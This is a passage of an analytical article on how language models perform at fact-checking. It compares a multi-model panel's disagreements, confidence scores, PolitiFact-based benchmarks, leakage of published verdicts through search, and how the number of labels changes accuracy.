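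Lenz leads with the last one, and it has a commercial reason to. *Fact-checking for any draft, before it goes out* is Lenz's sales page for a service in which models from several companies argue for and against a claim, and three automated reviewers then assess the arguments.

The choice of models matters as much as their number. All five models agreed on 365 claims, and exactly four agreed on another 246, for a total of 611. Jordanov and colleagues report that Sonar agreed with at least three of the other four models on 63% of 772 claims, or about 486. Sonar was therefore the lone dissenter on about 125 of the 611 claims, which is about half of the 246 with a single dissenter.

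Without Sonar, the other four models would have been unanimous on about 490 claims, and the panel disagreement rate would have been 51%. Without Grok, which was the lone dissenter on only about 15 claims, it would have been 62%. Including Sonar added 12 percentage points to the headline disagreement rate, three times the difference between the May and August versions. Sonar was not necessarily wrong on the claims where it alone dissented, as it may have done more research than the others and found real problems that they missed.

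Disagreement between pairs of models ranged from 24% for Gemini and Grok to 51% for Gemini and Sonar. The average of 37% falls just inside the range of 16% to 38% that Yang and Wang found for pairs of leading models on a multiple-choice exam.

### Same direction, different label

Gemini and Sonar disagreed most, and they also used the labels very differently:

| | True | Mostly True | Mixed | Mostly False | False |
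| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 60% | 7% | 4% | 5% | 23% |
| Sonar | 32% | 28% | 12% | 16% | 11% |
| Smaller of the two | 32% | 7% | 4% | 5% | 11% |

The two models can't both answer True on more than 32% of claims, because Sonar gave that answer only 32% of the time. Each of the other labels is likewise limited by the model that used it less often. These limits, shown in the bottom row, add up to 59%, the highest agreement possible given how often each model used each label. The models agreed on 49% of claims.

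Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance. If the two models had assigned labels at random in the proportions above, both would have answered True on 0.60 × 0.32 = 19% of claims. The other four labels add about 6%, for a chance agreement of 25%. Kappa is then:

(0.49 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.32

This is low, but even if the models had reached the 59% ceiling, kappa would have been only 0.45.

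The two models' label shares differ mainly in how strong the labels are, rather than in which side they fall on. True and Mostly True together make up 67% of Gemini's labels and 60% of Sonar's, while False and Mostly False make up 28% and 27%. With only three categories (true side, Mixed and false side), the highest agreement these shares allow rises from 59% to about 91%. The published tables don't show how often the two models actually landed on the same side.

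As in May, this could be a difference in how the models use the labels, with Gemini ignoring small errors that Sonar counts as minor caveats. But the same shares could also arise if Sonar's longer research turns up exceptions that Gemini never finds. Gemini's True would then mean that it found no caveat. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that any disagreement removed by adjusting for label use was only about wording.

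The claims with the widest splits suggest that both happen. Jordanov and colleagues list twenty of the 34 claims that received both True and False. Gemini answered either True or False on all twenty, and on eleven of them it was the only model to answer False. One of those eleven claims was that chickens existed before chicken eggs, which Claude and GPT rated Mixed, Sonar Mostly False and Grok True. The answer depends on whether a chicken egg is defined as one laid by a chicken or one that hatches into a chicken, and searching can't settle which definition to use.

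Another claim was that slavery is illegal in every country. Gemini answered True, Claude and Grok Mostly True, and GPT and Sonar False. The models may have differed over what counts as illegal (for example, whether a country needs a specific criminal penalty) or over what the laws of particular countries contain. A third claim was that the US Senate had approved a resolution halting military action against Iran. Claude and Gemini answered True, GPT and Sonar Mostly False, and Grok False. Senate votes are on the public record, so this looks more like a factual dispute, but some models may have rated the claim lower because of the word "halting", since a resolution that passes the Senate doesn't necessarily take effect.

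Jordanov and colleagues released the reasoning and sources behind each verdict, which the one-word answers in May lacked. So someone could read the reasoning on a sample of the 632 disputed claims and count how often the models state the same facts but choose different labels. The paper doesn't include such a count, which would probably be more informative about the disagreement than any of the percentages.

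### Confidence scores

The models gave a confidence of 9 or 10 on 76% of their answers, but they used the scale differently. Gemini averaged 9.5 and gave a 10 on 69% of claims, while Claude averaged 8.2 and gave a 10 on 18%. The models agreed much less on confidence (ordinal alpha of 0.44) than on verdicts (0.77). Claude routinely gave an 8, while Gemini did so on just 13 claims, so an 8 does not mean the same degree of doubt from both models.

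Jordanov and colleagues then grouped the claims by the lowest confidence any of the five models gave. The row below for 7 or 8 comes from subtracting their published groups from one another.

| Lowest confidence on the panel | Claims | Any disagreement | Substantive disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 or less | 149 | 86% | 54% |
| 7 or 8 | 397 | about 86% | about 35% |
| 9 or 10 | 451 | 36% | 3% |

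On the 126 claims where every model gave a 10, only 9% had any disagreement and virtually none had a substantive one.

This is a strong relationship, yet Jordanov and colleagues write in their abstract that confidence does not reliably indicate whether the panel will agree. Their explanation is that the lowest of five scores is informative but a single model's score is not. The distinction would matter in practice because a person who asks one chatbot sees only one score. But Jordanov and colleagues don't publish a breakdown by any single model's confidence, and their tables suggest that Claude's score is informative by itself.

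Claude gave a score of 9 or 10 on 502 claims, including all 451 on which every model did. At most 15 of those 451 had a substantive disagreement. Even if all of the other 51 had one too, the total would be 66 out of 502, or 13%. The study found 232 substantive disagreements, so at least 166 must be among the 495 claims on which Claude gave an 8 or less, which is at least 33% of them. Claude's score alone therefore separates a group of claims with few substantive disagreements from a group with many, although some of these scores came from the substitute, Opus 4.8. Gemini's score can't do the same, because it was 9 or 10 on 960 of the 997 claims.

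Gemini's few low confidence scores are probably mistakes. It gave a confidence of 1, defined in the prompt as completely uncertain, on 24 claims, and never gave a score from 2 to 7. All 24 verdicts were True or False, whereas the other models' low-confidence verdicts were nearly all in the middle of the scale. At most three of the 24 claims had a substantive disagreement. Gemini may have treated 1 as full certainty, as on a probability scale from 0 to 1. If so, these claims don't belong in the table's first row, and removing them raises that row's rate of substantive disagreement from 54% to more than 60%.

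Confidence also depends on the label. The models gave a confidence of 9 or 10 to 92% of their True verdicts and 84% of their False verdicts, but to only about half of the verdicts in between. If all five models are very confident about a claim, it is therefore likely that they all find it plainly true or plainly false, so their agreement is not surprising. Lenz seems to follow a similar rule on its more expensive plans, where it guarantees a verdict only if the verdict is True or False, its panel is highly confident and there are enough independent sources.

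None of these figures show whether confident verdicts are more often correct. For example, if five models find the same mistaken article, they may all answer True with a confidence of 10.

### The missing repeat runs and human verdicts

Jordanov had said on Hacker News that the next version would measure how often a model changes its own verdict, but the August study again has only one run per claim, which Jordanov and colleagues list as a limitation. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is about chatbots whose answers change from day to day. Some of the 37% disagreement between an average pair of models must be variation of this kind, but how much is unknown.

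The lack of reference verdicts is the larger gap. By the same argument used in May, the models' average error rate is now at least 23%, down from at least 25%. This minimum still depends on the assumption that only one label can be right for each claim. The definitions make that assumption somewhat safer, but it remains doubtful for the 400 claims on which the models were only one step apart.

In May, Jordanov announced a companion study in which people would label all 1,000 claims, to score both the five models and Lenz's own verdicts. By August, Jordanov and colleagues wrote only that they were "looking into" having the new claims labelled. In mid-November, the study's page still had that sentence, and the August version was still current. Without those labels, nobody can tell whether Sonar's many qualified verdicts or Gemini's unqualified ones are closer to the truth.

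## Web search and supplied evidence: fifteen models on PolitiFact claims

PolitiFact has rated politicians' statements and viral posts since 2007, so a test built on its archive has the reference verdicts that the Lenz studies lack. In November 2025, DeVerna and colleagues published such a test of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, all released in 2024 or early 2025. Their main comparison covers 6,137 claims. The models chose one of PolitiFact's six labels (True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire) or answered "Not Enough Information". The prompt defined each label.

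Nine standard models relied only on what they had learned in training. Other models could reason at length before answering, search the web, or both. DeVerna and colleagues then tested every model again with summaries of PolitiFact articles in the prompt. The table gives macro F1 for some of the models.

| Model | Without summaries | With six summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
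| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o Search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Without web search or supplied evidence, the nine standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32. PolitiFact rated 1,931 of the 6,137 claims False, so a program that always answered False would have an accuracy of 31%. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 32%, did better than that. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 27%.

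Reasoning improved scores only slightly. DeVerna and colleagues report an average gain of 0.06, but this covers only the three models that improved. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than the standard Gemini 2.0 Flash, and including it lowers the average to 0.04. Most of the gain came from o1, which scored 0.12 higher than GPT-4o.

Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. OpenAI offered the search versions as separate models, so these are not quite comparisons of one model with and without search. Google's search was a setting on the same model, and it lowered the scores of both Gemini models by 0.04 or 0.05. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 responses, and Flash Thinking never did. DeVerna and colleagues suspect that Gemini had trouble finding useful pages. It may also have searched rarely, or searched without linking to what it found.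 The result applies to Google's search feature in early 2025 and doesn't show that search can't help Gemini. When Lenz compared a later Gemini with and without search, a quarter of the labels differed.

### How abstentions affect the scores

DeVerna and colleagues left "Not Enough Information" out of the macro F1 average but kept the claims on which a model gave that answer. If a model abstains on a claim that PolitiFact rated False, its recall for False drops, just as it would after a wrong answer. A wrong answer of Mostly False would also lower the model's precision for that label, whereas an abstention doesn't lower precision for any of the six labels. An abstention therefore lowers the model's score less than a wrong answer would, but more than excluding the claim would.

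With six summaries, GPT-4o had an average precision of 0.97 and an average recall of 0.85, the kind of gap that abstentions produce. Models given summaries typically abstained on fewer than 10% of claims. If GPT-4o abstained on 8%, its accuracy of 86% over all claims would be 93% over the claims it answered.

The published abstention rates cover only the tests with summaries. This gap matters most for the low scores of 0.14–0.32 that models got without help. Declining to answer lowers recall just as a wrong label does, so readers can't tell from the paper how much each contributed to those scores.

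DeVerna and colleagues also tested whether models abstained at the right times. They counted an abstention as correct if the summary of the matching PolitiFact article was missing from the prompt, and as a mistake if it was there. The models did badly by this standard, often answering when the summary was missing and abstaining when it was present. But the standard penalizes a model that answers correctly from memory, or from a summary about a nearly identical claim. The matching summary was missing for only about 3% of claims, so there were few cases in which abstaining would have counted as correct.

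### Summaries that contained the answer

DeVerna and colleagues built the summaries by having GPT-3.5 condense each of 24,451 PolitiFact articles into a paragraph, then adding PolitiFact's verdict in brackets at the end. For each test claim, a retrieval program picked the three, six or nine most similar summaries. The matching summary was among the top three for 96% of claims and the top six for 98%.

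The prompt therefore almost always contained the reference verdict. A model could score highly by identifying which summary was about the claim and copying its label, without weighing any evidence. A model that did this perfectly with six summaries would match PolitiFact on 98% of claims. The best system, GPT-4o Search with summaries, matched it on 92%. That system gave the right label to at least 93% of the claims in every category except Pants on Fire, where it was right on 64%. It probably labelled most of the other Pants on Fire claims False, even though the summary usually gave PolitiFact's label.

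DeVerna and colleagues conclude that "leading models can map evidence to correct labels when quality information is present." Their experiment can't establish this, because the models received the label along with the evidence. Removing the bracketed verdict would have improved the test but not fully fixed it. GPT-3.5 had the verdict when it wrote each summary and was instructed to focus on the article's main conclusion, so the verdict would still have been clear from many summaries.

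Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, came closer to testing judgement on its own. They tested a small open model on 293 claims from three public datasets, supplying evidence that human annotators had collected. The model received the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. On the real-world claims from AVeriTeC, it still chose the correct label out of four only about 71% of the time. Automatic checks meant to catch unsupported verdicts then lowered its accuracy to 65%.

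Some errors occurred even when the model had the evidence it needed. One claim said that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country. The model received a sentence stating that the holiday does honour them and reasoned that the claim was refuted, but its verdict was "supported". When the same model had to find the evidence in full collections of web pages or Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

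Giving the models PolitiFact summaries raised their macro F1 by an average of 233%. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary for general readers, describes this as a 233% improvement in accuracy, which is a different measure. The percentage is relative to each model's starting score, so it is largest for the models that started lowest. Llama 3.2 11B improved by 351%, from 0.15 to 0.66, while GPT-4o Search improved by 21%, from 0.76 to 0.92.

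### How often search led to PolitiFact's own article

The search-enabled GPT models could also find PolitiFact's verdict online. Without summaries, GPT-4o Search linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its responses and GPT-4o mini Search in 44%. With summaries, they did so in 59% and 45%. These are minimum figures for leakage, since a model can read a page without linking to it, or find another fact-checker's verdict on the same claim. Both models often cited FactCheck.org and Snopes.

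It is possible to work out how much of the gain these links could explain. GPT-4o Search had an accuracy of 77%. Even if it was right every time it linked to the PolitiFact article, it must also have been right on at least this share of the other claims:

(0.77 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 57%

That is about twice GPT-4o's accuracy without search, so search either helped in other ways or found verdicts that the model didn't link to. GPT-4o mini Search had an accuracy of 61%, and the same calculation gives a minimum of 30%, just above the 27% that GPT-4o mini achieved without search. Nearly all of the smaller model's gain could therefore have come from claims where it linked to the PolitiFact article.

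DeVerna and colleagues designed the test without summaries to resemble ordinary use, in which someone types a claim into a chatbot and reads the answer. Leakage is not a problem for that purpose, and it may be common in practice because false claims often circulate for years after a fact-checker has checked them. The supplied summaries also resemble what a fact-checking organisation could build from its own archive.

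But we can't infer much from either result about how models would handle a new claim that no one has fact-checked. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that their models might do worse on breaking news. The six-label scale makes this problem worse, because a model that finds PolitiFact's article can copy "Half True" exactly, while one that weighs the same evidence independently might reasonably choose "Mostly False" and be marked wrong.

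### Search with newer models

The 2025 figures are now several model generations old. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) has since tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026 that was also on the first Lenz panel, on 2,159 PolitiFact claims. The model scored how misleading each claim was, and the researchers used a cut-off to sort the scores into true and false. The macro F1 was 0.725, with a recall of 91% for claims on the false side of PolitiFact's scale but 66% for those on the true side. This macro F1 can't be compared with GPT-4o's 0.26, because choosing between two labels is much easier than choosing among six.

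In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of search on newer claims. They took claims from posts made on X in 2025 that had received a Community Note, a correction written by volunteers, and used the notes to label each claim True or False. The macro F1 scores below are for 3,578 claims in five languages.

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | With web search |
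| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Every model scored best with search, including Gemini, which had gained nothing from it in the PolitiFact test. Reasoning raised the scores of two of the three models by far more than the 0.06 that DeVerna and colleagues found, although the labels and claims were different. Leakage is possible here too, because the notes had been public on X for months when the models searched. Grok cited about 22 pages per claim, many of them on social platforms. Singh and colleagues saved the models' searches and sources, so other researchers can check how often the notes appeared in the results.

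Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, tested GPT-5.4 with and without OpenAI's web search on six datasets. They also tested Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, with their own search tool, which blocked fact-checking sites and any page dated after the claim. They describe no such restrictions for OpenAI's search. The figures are accuracies.

| Dataset | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with its own search | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with restricted search |
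| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVeriTeC | 53% | 77% | 48% | 58% |
| QuanTemp++ | 44% | 65% | 36% | 50% |
| ClaimPlus | 51% | 67% | 34% | 55% |
| SciFact | 79% | 79% | 53% | 69% |
| Climate-FEVER | 49% | 46% | 44% | 42% |
| HealthFC | 61% | 56% | 41% | 30% |
| Average | 56% | 65% | 42% | 51% |

With web search, GPT-5.4 gained 16 to 24 points on AVeriTeC, QuanTemp++ and ClaimPlus, whose claims come from professional fact-checkers. It gained nothing on the other three datasets, whose verdicts rest on research abstracts, Wikipedia or medical reviews. GPT-5.4 may have gained by finding published fact-checks, but search seems to help with fact-checkers' claims even when it doesn't turn up the verdict, because Qwen3-8B gained 10 to 21 points on them with the fact-checkers' sites blocked. The two models differ most clearly on AVeriTeC, where GPT-5.4 gained more than twice as much. Access to published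 fact-checks, a better model or a better search engine could each explain that difference.

The losses on HealthFC have a different cause. The reference verdict for more than half of its claims is that there isn't enough evidence. GPT-5.4 gave that answer on 60% of those claims without search and 46% with it. After finding pages on a treatment, it was apparently more likely to conclude that the treatment did or didn't work.

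### Keeping the answer out of reach

To measure judgement rather than recall, an evaluator can use claims newer than the models' training data. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, tested this approach on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, using 901 claims from the last three months of 2025. They asked each model to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared its evidence with the evidence in the professional fact-checker's article. For 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model, the evidence was similar enough to suggest that the model already had the information it needed.

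Many of these claims were newly worded but could be judged from older facts. One was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. A model can reject this if it has learned that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about recent news. Models without internet access answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of them correctly.

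He and colleagues then had the models check all 901 claims with web search. Macro F1 was 2 to 11 points higher on the claims that a model already seemed to have information about. Those claims may also have been easier to check, which could explain some of the gap. On the 154 claims that none of the six models seemed to have information about, the best macro F1 across three labels was 0.56. No model's accuracy exceeded 64%, although always answering "Refuted" would have scored 68%.

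Using new claims doesn't prevent leakage through search. He and colleagues took their claims from published fact-checks, so each verdict was already online. To rule out leakage, an evaluator would have to run the models before any fact-checker publishes a verdict and score them afterwards.

#### Limiting search by date

For older claims, evaluators often restrict search to pages from before the claim was made. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked whether search engines enforce such limits. They used 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known, and collected about 100 pages per question with the date filter set to the day the question opened. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

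The filters fail because a page's date is a poor guide to when its contents last changed. One page about missile tests, first published in 2017, had been updated with launches up to 2023. A 2016 article on the same subject was unchanged, but its sidebar linked to news of a launch in December 2023. Other pages displayed the wrong date. A fact-checking model that reads only a few pages would encounter such leaks less often than these figures imply, because they count any leak among about 100 pages.

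Stricter filtering helps but doesn't remove every leak. *OracleProto* (2026), another forecasting study, audited 10,000 search results that had passed a date filter and found that 1.37% still revealed later events. If the leaks were spread evenly, a model that read 20 results per question would encounter one on about a quarter of the questions.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much evidence published after a claim improves fact-checking accuracy. They recovered publication dates for the evidence supplied with AVeriTeC, removed pages from fact-checking sites, and had the open model Qwen3-14B label each claim as supported or refuted. Its accuracy was 78.2% with only evidence from before the claim and 84.4% with all the evidence. Only part of this gain of about 6 points comes from hindsight, because they found no evidence with an early enough date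 for 54% of the claims, and the model had to judge those without any. Where there was earlier evidence, adding the later pages raised accuracy by 3.1 points. On QuanTemp++, where only 4% of the evidence was later than the claim, adding it made no difference.

Another test for memorised outcomes gave the model no evidence and replaced the names in each claim with placeholders. The share of true claims that it recognised as true fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy obscured this drop, falling by only 3 points, because the model answered False more often and most of the claims were false.

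#### Blocking sites and keeping logs

Blocking fact-checkers' sites is simple, but any list of them will be incomplete. The list used for *OpenFC* covers 29 sites, plus web addresses that contain phrases such as "fact-check", so that it blocks a newspaper's fact-checking section without blocking its news pages. It would not block an ordinary news story that reports PolitiFact's conclusion, or a blog that copies that conclusion.

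The filter in *RAEGNet* (2026) also removes reposts, near-copies and any page that states a verdict on the claim, and a language model then screens the remaining pages for less obvious signs of the verdict. This excludes some legitimate evidence. For example, the filter may treat a health ministry's statement that directly contradicts a rumour as a leaked verdict, although a human fact-checker would rightly start with that statement.

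Evaluators can measure leakage by logging the pages that a model opens, although this doesn't prevent it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such logs in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* to study models answering medical exam questions. They searched the logs for addresses of sites that host exam questions, text that matched the question, and pages that contained both the question and its answer. On one older exam set, the model found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online, and it got more than 95% of those questions right.

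Even so, they estimate that leakage inflated overall scores by at most 4%. A leaked answer only raises the score if the model would otherwise have been wrong, and models already do well on many of these exams. The effect could be much larger when models choose among PolitiFact's six labels, since GPT-4o was right on only 27% of claims without search. A log of the pages GPT-4o Search opened would show how often it read PolitiFact's article for the 54% of claims where it didn't link to that article.

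## Two, three or five labels: how the answer scale changes the score

Some of the low scores that DeVerna and colleagues found without search come from the number of labels on PolitiFact's scale. Sahitaj and colleagues measured this effect by testing the same models on the same claims with five, three and two labels. Their best model matched PolitiFact on 40.5% of claims with five labels and 73.4% with two. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher on every scale, but anyone comparing accuracy figures still has to account for the number of labels.

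### The same claims on three scales

Sahitaj and colleagues collected 17,856 claims by public figures that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and January 2024. They left out social media posts because PolitiFact had rated most of those false. They tested four open models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each prompt listed the labels and included one worked example per label, and the model wrote an analysis before its verdict. They ran every claim three times and used the majority verdict. They did this both without evidence and with the top ten search results, with fact-checks removed.

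| Model | Evidence | Five labels | Three labels | Two labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 27.3% | 46.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 32.1% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 29.3% | 47.2% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 33.9% | 52.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 35.6% | 54.2% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 38.9% | 55.6% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 35.7% | 55.6% | 70.7% |
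| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 40.5% | 58.9% | 73.4% |
| Always the most common label | – | 29.3% | 47.3% | 52.7% |

These figures are accuracies. The published F1 scores for two labels seem to contain a mistake, because micro F1 should equal accuracy when every claim gets one label, but the published values differ.

The number of labels affected scores more than anything else in the test. Going from five labels to two added 33 points for the best model, while evidence added between 1 and 5. With evidence, the switch to two labels also widened Llama 3.3 70B's lead over the 3B model from 8 points to 18.

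Guessing explains part of the rise. A program that picked labels at random, in the proportions PolitiFact used, would be right on 21% of claims with five labels, 37% with three and 50% with two. Correcting the best model's accuracy for guessing, in the same way as kappa, gives 0.24, 0.35 and 0.47, so it still did better on the coarser scales. The 3B model without evidence showed no such improvement. It scored 50.4% with two labels, about the same as random guessing, and on every scale it scored below a program that always gives the most common label.

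In Sahitaj and colleagues' tests, evidence raised accuracy by an average of 4 to 5 points for the two small models and 2 to 4 points for the two large ones. These results don't support their conclusion that larger models benefit most from evidence.

### Which labels the models confused

The accuracies that Sahitaj and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of which PolitiFact labels the models confused, though the paper doesn't break down the models' verdicts by label. Llama 3.3 70B with evidence was wrong on 59.5% of claims with five labels, 41.1% with three and 26.6% with two. The three-label scale merges True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False, and the two-label scale also merges Half True with the true side. If the model gave equivalent answers on each scale, about 18 points of its five-label errors were confusions within the True and False pairs. Another 15 points or so were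 confusions between Half True and the true side. The remaining 27 points were errors across the line between Half True and Mostly False.

On this estimate, more than half of the five-label errors don't count as errors on the two-label scale. It is only an estimate because the models answered again for each scale, and having fewer options may have changed their judgments.

A different problem is that models hardly use labels that don't lie between true and false. Wang and colleagues found that several strong systems answered "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence" so rarely that they missed nearly all the claims where one of those verdicts was correct.

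### Where Half True belongs

Sahitaj and colleagues reduced PolitiFact's six labels to five by counting Pants on Fire as False, because they were interested in whether a claim is true, not whether it is ridiculous. For two labels, they also had to count Half True as either true or false, and they chose true.

Other researchers instead counted partly true claims as false. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, relabelled Half True as "Partly False/Misleading" and counted it as False. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) also counts "mixture" as false, on the grounds that a statement with both true and false elements is inaccurate overall. It treats "unproven" as false too, which is harder to defend.

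PolitiFact's definitions don't make clear which of the remaining labels a Half True claim should get. A Half True claim is partly accurate but "leaves out important details or takes things out of context". Sahitaj and colleagues kept PolitiFact's definitions for the remaining labels, so Mostly True meant accurate but in need of clarification, and Mostly False meant containing some truth but ignoring critical facts. A claim that leaves out important details seems closer to Mostly False, so a model that followed the definitions could choose that label and be marked wrong.

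Label names can also mislead. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), PolitiFact renamed its "Barely True" label "Mostly False" in 2011 to reduce misinterpretation. Anyone who merged the older labels into true and false by name would have grouped "Barely True" claims with the true ones.

Half True claims make up 20% of the set that Sahitaj and colleagues used, so counting them as true or as false can change a model's accuracy by up to 20 points, even if its answers stay the same. The choice also changes what counts as a good score, because always answering "true" is right on 53% of claims if Half True counts as true, and always answering "false" is right on 67% if it counts as false.

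### One set of verdicts, scored three ways

The merging rule can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a fact-checker and two models have each judged ten invented claims using five labels.

| Claims | Fact-checker | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | True | True | Mostly True |
| 3 | Mostly True | Mostly True | True |
| 4 | Mostly True | Mostly False | Mostly True |
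| 5 and 6 | Half True | Mostly False | Mostly True |
| 7 | Mostly False | Mostly False | False |
| 8 | Mostly False | Mostly False | Mostly False |
| 9 | False | False | Mostly False |
| 10 | False | False | False |

With five labels, Model A matches the fact-checker on seven claims and Model B on three. If the evaluator merges the labels into two and counts Half True as true, Model A still has three errors, because it put claims 4, 5 and 6 on the false side, and Model B has none. If Half True counts as false instead, Model A is right about claims 5 and 6 and Model B is wrong about them.

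| Scoring | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five labels | 70% | 30% |
| Two labels, Half True counts as true | 70% | 100% |
| Two labels, Half True counts as false | 90% | 80% |

A newsroom that wants to reproduce PolitiFact's ratings would choose Model A. One that only wants to know whether a claim is closer to true or false has to decide how to treat half-truths before choosing a model.

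Changing the number of labels doesn't always change how models rank. *InFi-Check* (2026), a study of models that classify the errors in machine-written text, rescored the same predictions on coarser labels, and its own models kept a clear lead. But disputed labels do affect rankings. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) examined 1,749 fact-verification test items and found that 7% had the wrong reference label and another 9% were ambiguous. Llama 3.1 8B ranked ninth on the corrected, unambiguous items but third on the ambiguous ones, though its score on those was still very low.

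An evaluator who has collected verdicts on five labels can easily rescore them under several merging rules and publish the results, but one who offered only two labels can't recover the finer verdicts.

### Five verdicts, but only True or False to choose from

Saju and colleagues gathered 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages, dating from 2007 to 2024, and converted the fact-checkers' many ratings into five standard verdicts. But they asked the models, which had no search access, to answer only "true", "false" or "no verdict", and then merged the five reference verdicts into two.

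The reported accuracies must exclude claims on which a model gave no verdict, since GPT-4o left 43% of claims unanswered and could not otherwise have scored 73%. The last column below counts unanswered claims as wrong.

| Model | No verdict | Accuracy when it answered | Correct, as a share of all claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 73% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17% | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 64% | 57% |
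| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 55% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37% | 53% | 34% |

GPT-4o ranks first by one measure but well behind two weaker models by the other. The first measure is more useful for a reader who will check the unanswered claims elsewhere.

Saju and colleagues analysed GPT-3.5's errors in most detail. Its error rate ranged from 12.5% for Dutch to 49.9% for Serbian, and from 22% for health and pandemics to 37% for the economy and environment. These gaps may partly reflect differences between fact-checkers. If an organisation mostly debunks hoaxes, a model can get most of its claims right by answering "false", whereas an organisation that checks politicians' statistics gives more mixed verdicts. The merging rule also contributes to the gaps, because the odds of a correct answer were about half as high for partly true or misleading claims as for false ones. Some of those "errors" will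 be cases where the model answered "true" to a half-true claim.

The finding in the paper's title has a similar weakness. All five models were less accurate on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions. GPT-3.5, for example, was wrong on 41% of the claims stated as facts and 21% of the opinions. But GPT-3.5 also sorted the claims into these two groups, and it classed 60% of them as opinions. One of these was a false factual claim, in German, that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and therefore came from a laboratory. If many of the "opinions" are conspiracy theories like this, they may be easier to recognise as false.

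#### A different prompt for each model

Saju and colleagues also adjusted the prompt for each family of models. The GPT models received the basic instruction. Llama and Mixtral were also told that they were multilingual models with knowledge of the world, and their formatting instructions differed slightly. The researchers made these changes by hand, using a small set of test claims, until each model reliably returned the expected labels.

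They argue that this made the comparison fair. A single prompt favours whichever model it suits, and a model that writes a sentence instead of "true" isn't necessarily a bad judge. But the results then reflect both the model and its prompt. Mixtral gave no verdict twice as often as GPT-3.5, and readers can't tell whether its prompt contributed. Running every model with every prompt would have shown how much the wording mattered.

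In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,200 PolitiFact claims, using 20 wordings of the same instruction and six labels. With any two wordings, a model chose the same label for only 46% to 71% of the claims. Yet the models' average closeness to PolitiFact's ratings varied by at most 3 points. Liu calls the models stable on this task, but only their overall scores were stable. Tuning the wording may therefore change many individual verdicts without changing the score much.

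The strangest result in the table is that Llama 3.1 8B beat the 70B version by 9 points. Wording can't explain this, because both models had the same prompt. In the two-label test by Sahitaj and colleagues, the larger model won by 14 points when neither was given evidence. But Saju and colleagues ran the small model on their own server and the large one through a commercial service, which may have affected the scores. When they later ran the small model both ways on newer claims, its accuracy on claims about recent events was 58% on their server and 61% through the service, and it declined to answer much less often on their server. The different claims, the option to give no verdict and the opposite treatment of Half True could also have contributed.

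### Alternatives to a single label

#### Defining the labels

Sahitaj et al. and DeVerna et al. defined every label in their prompts, and their models still did poorly without evidence. Neither group tried the same prompt without definitions, so the benefit of defining labels is unknown. After Lenz added definitions in August, its models still disagreed mostly about the intermediate verdicts.

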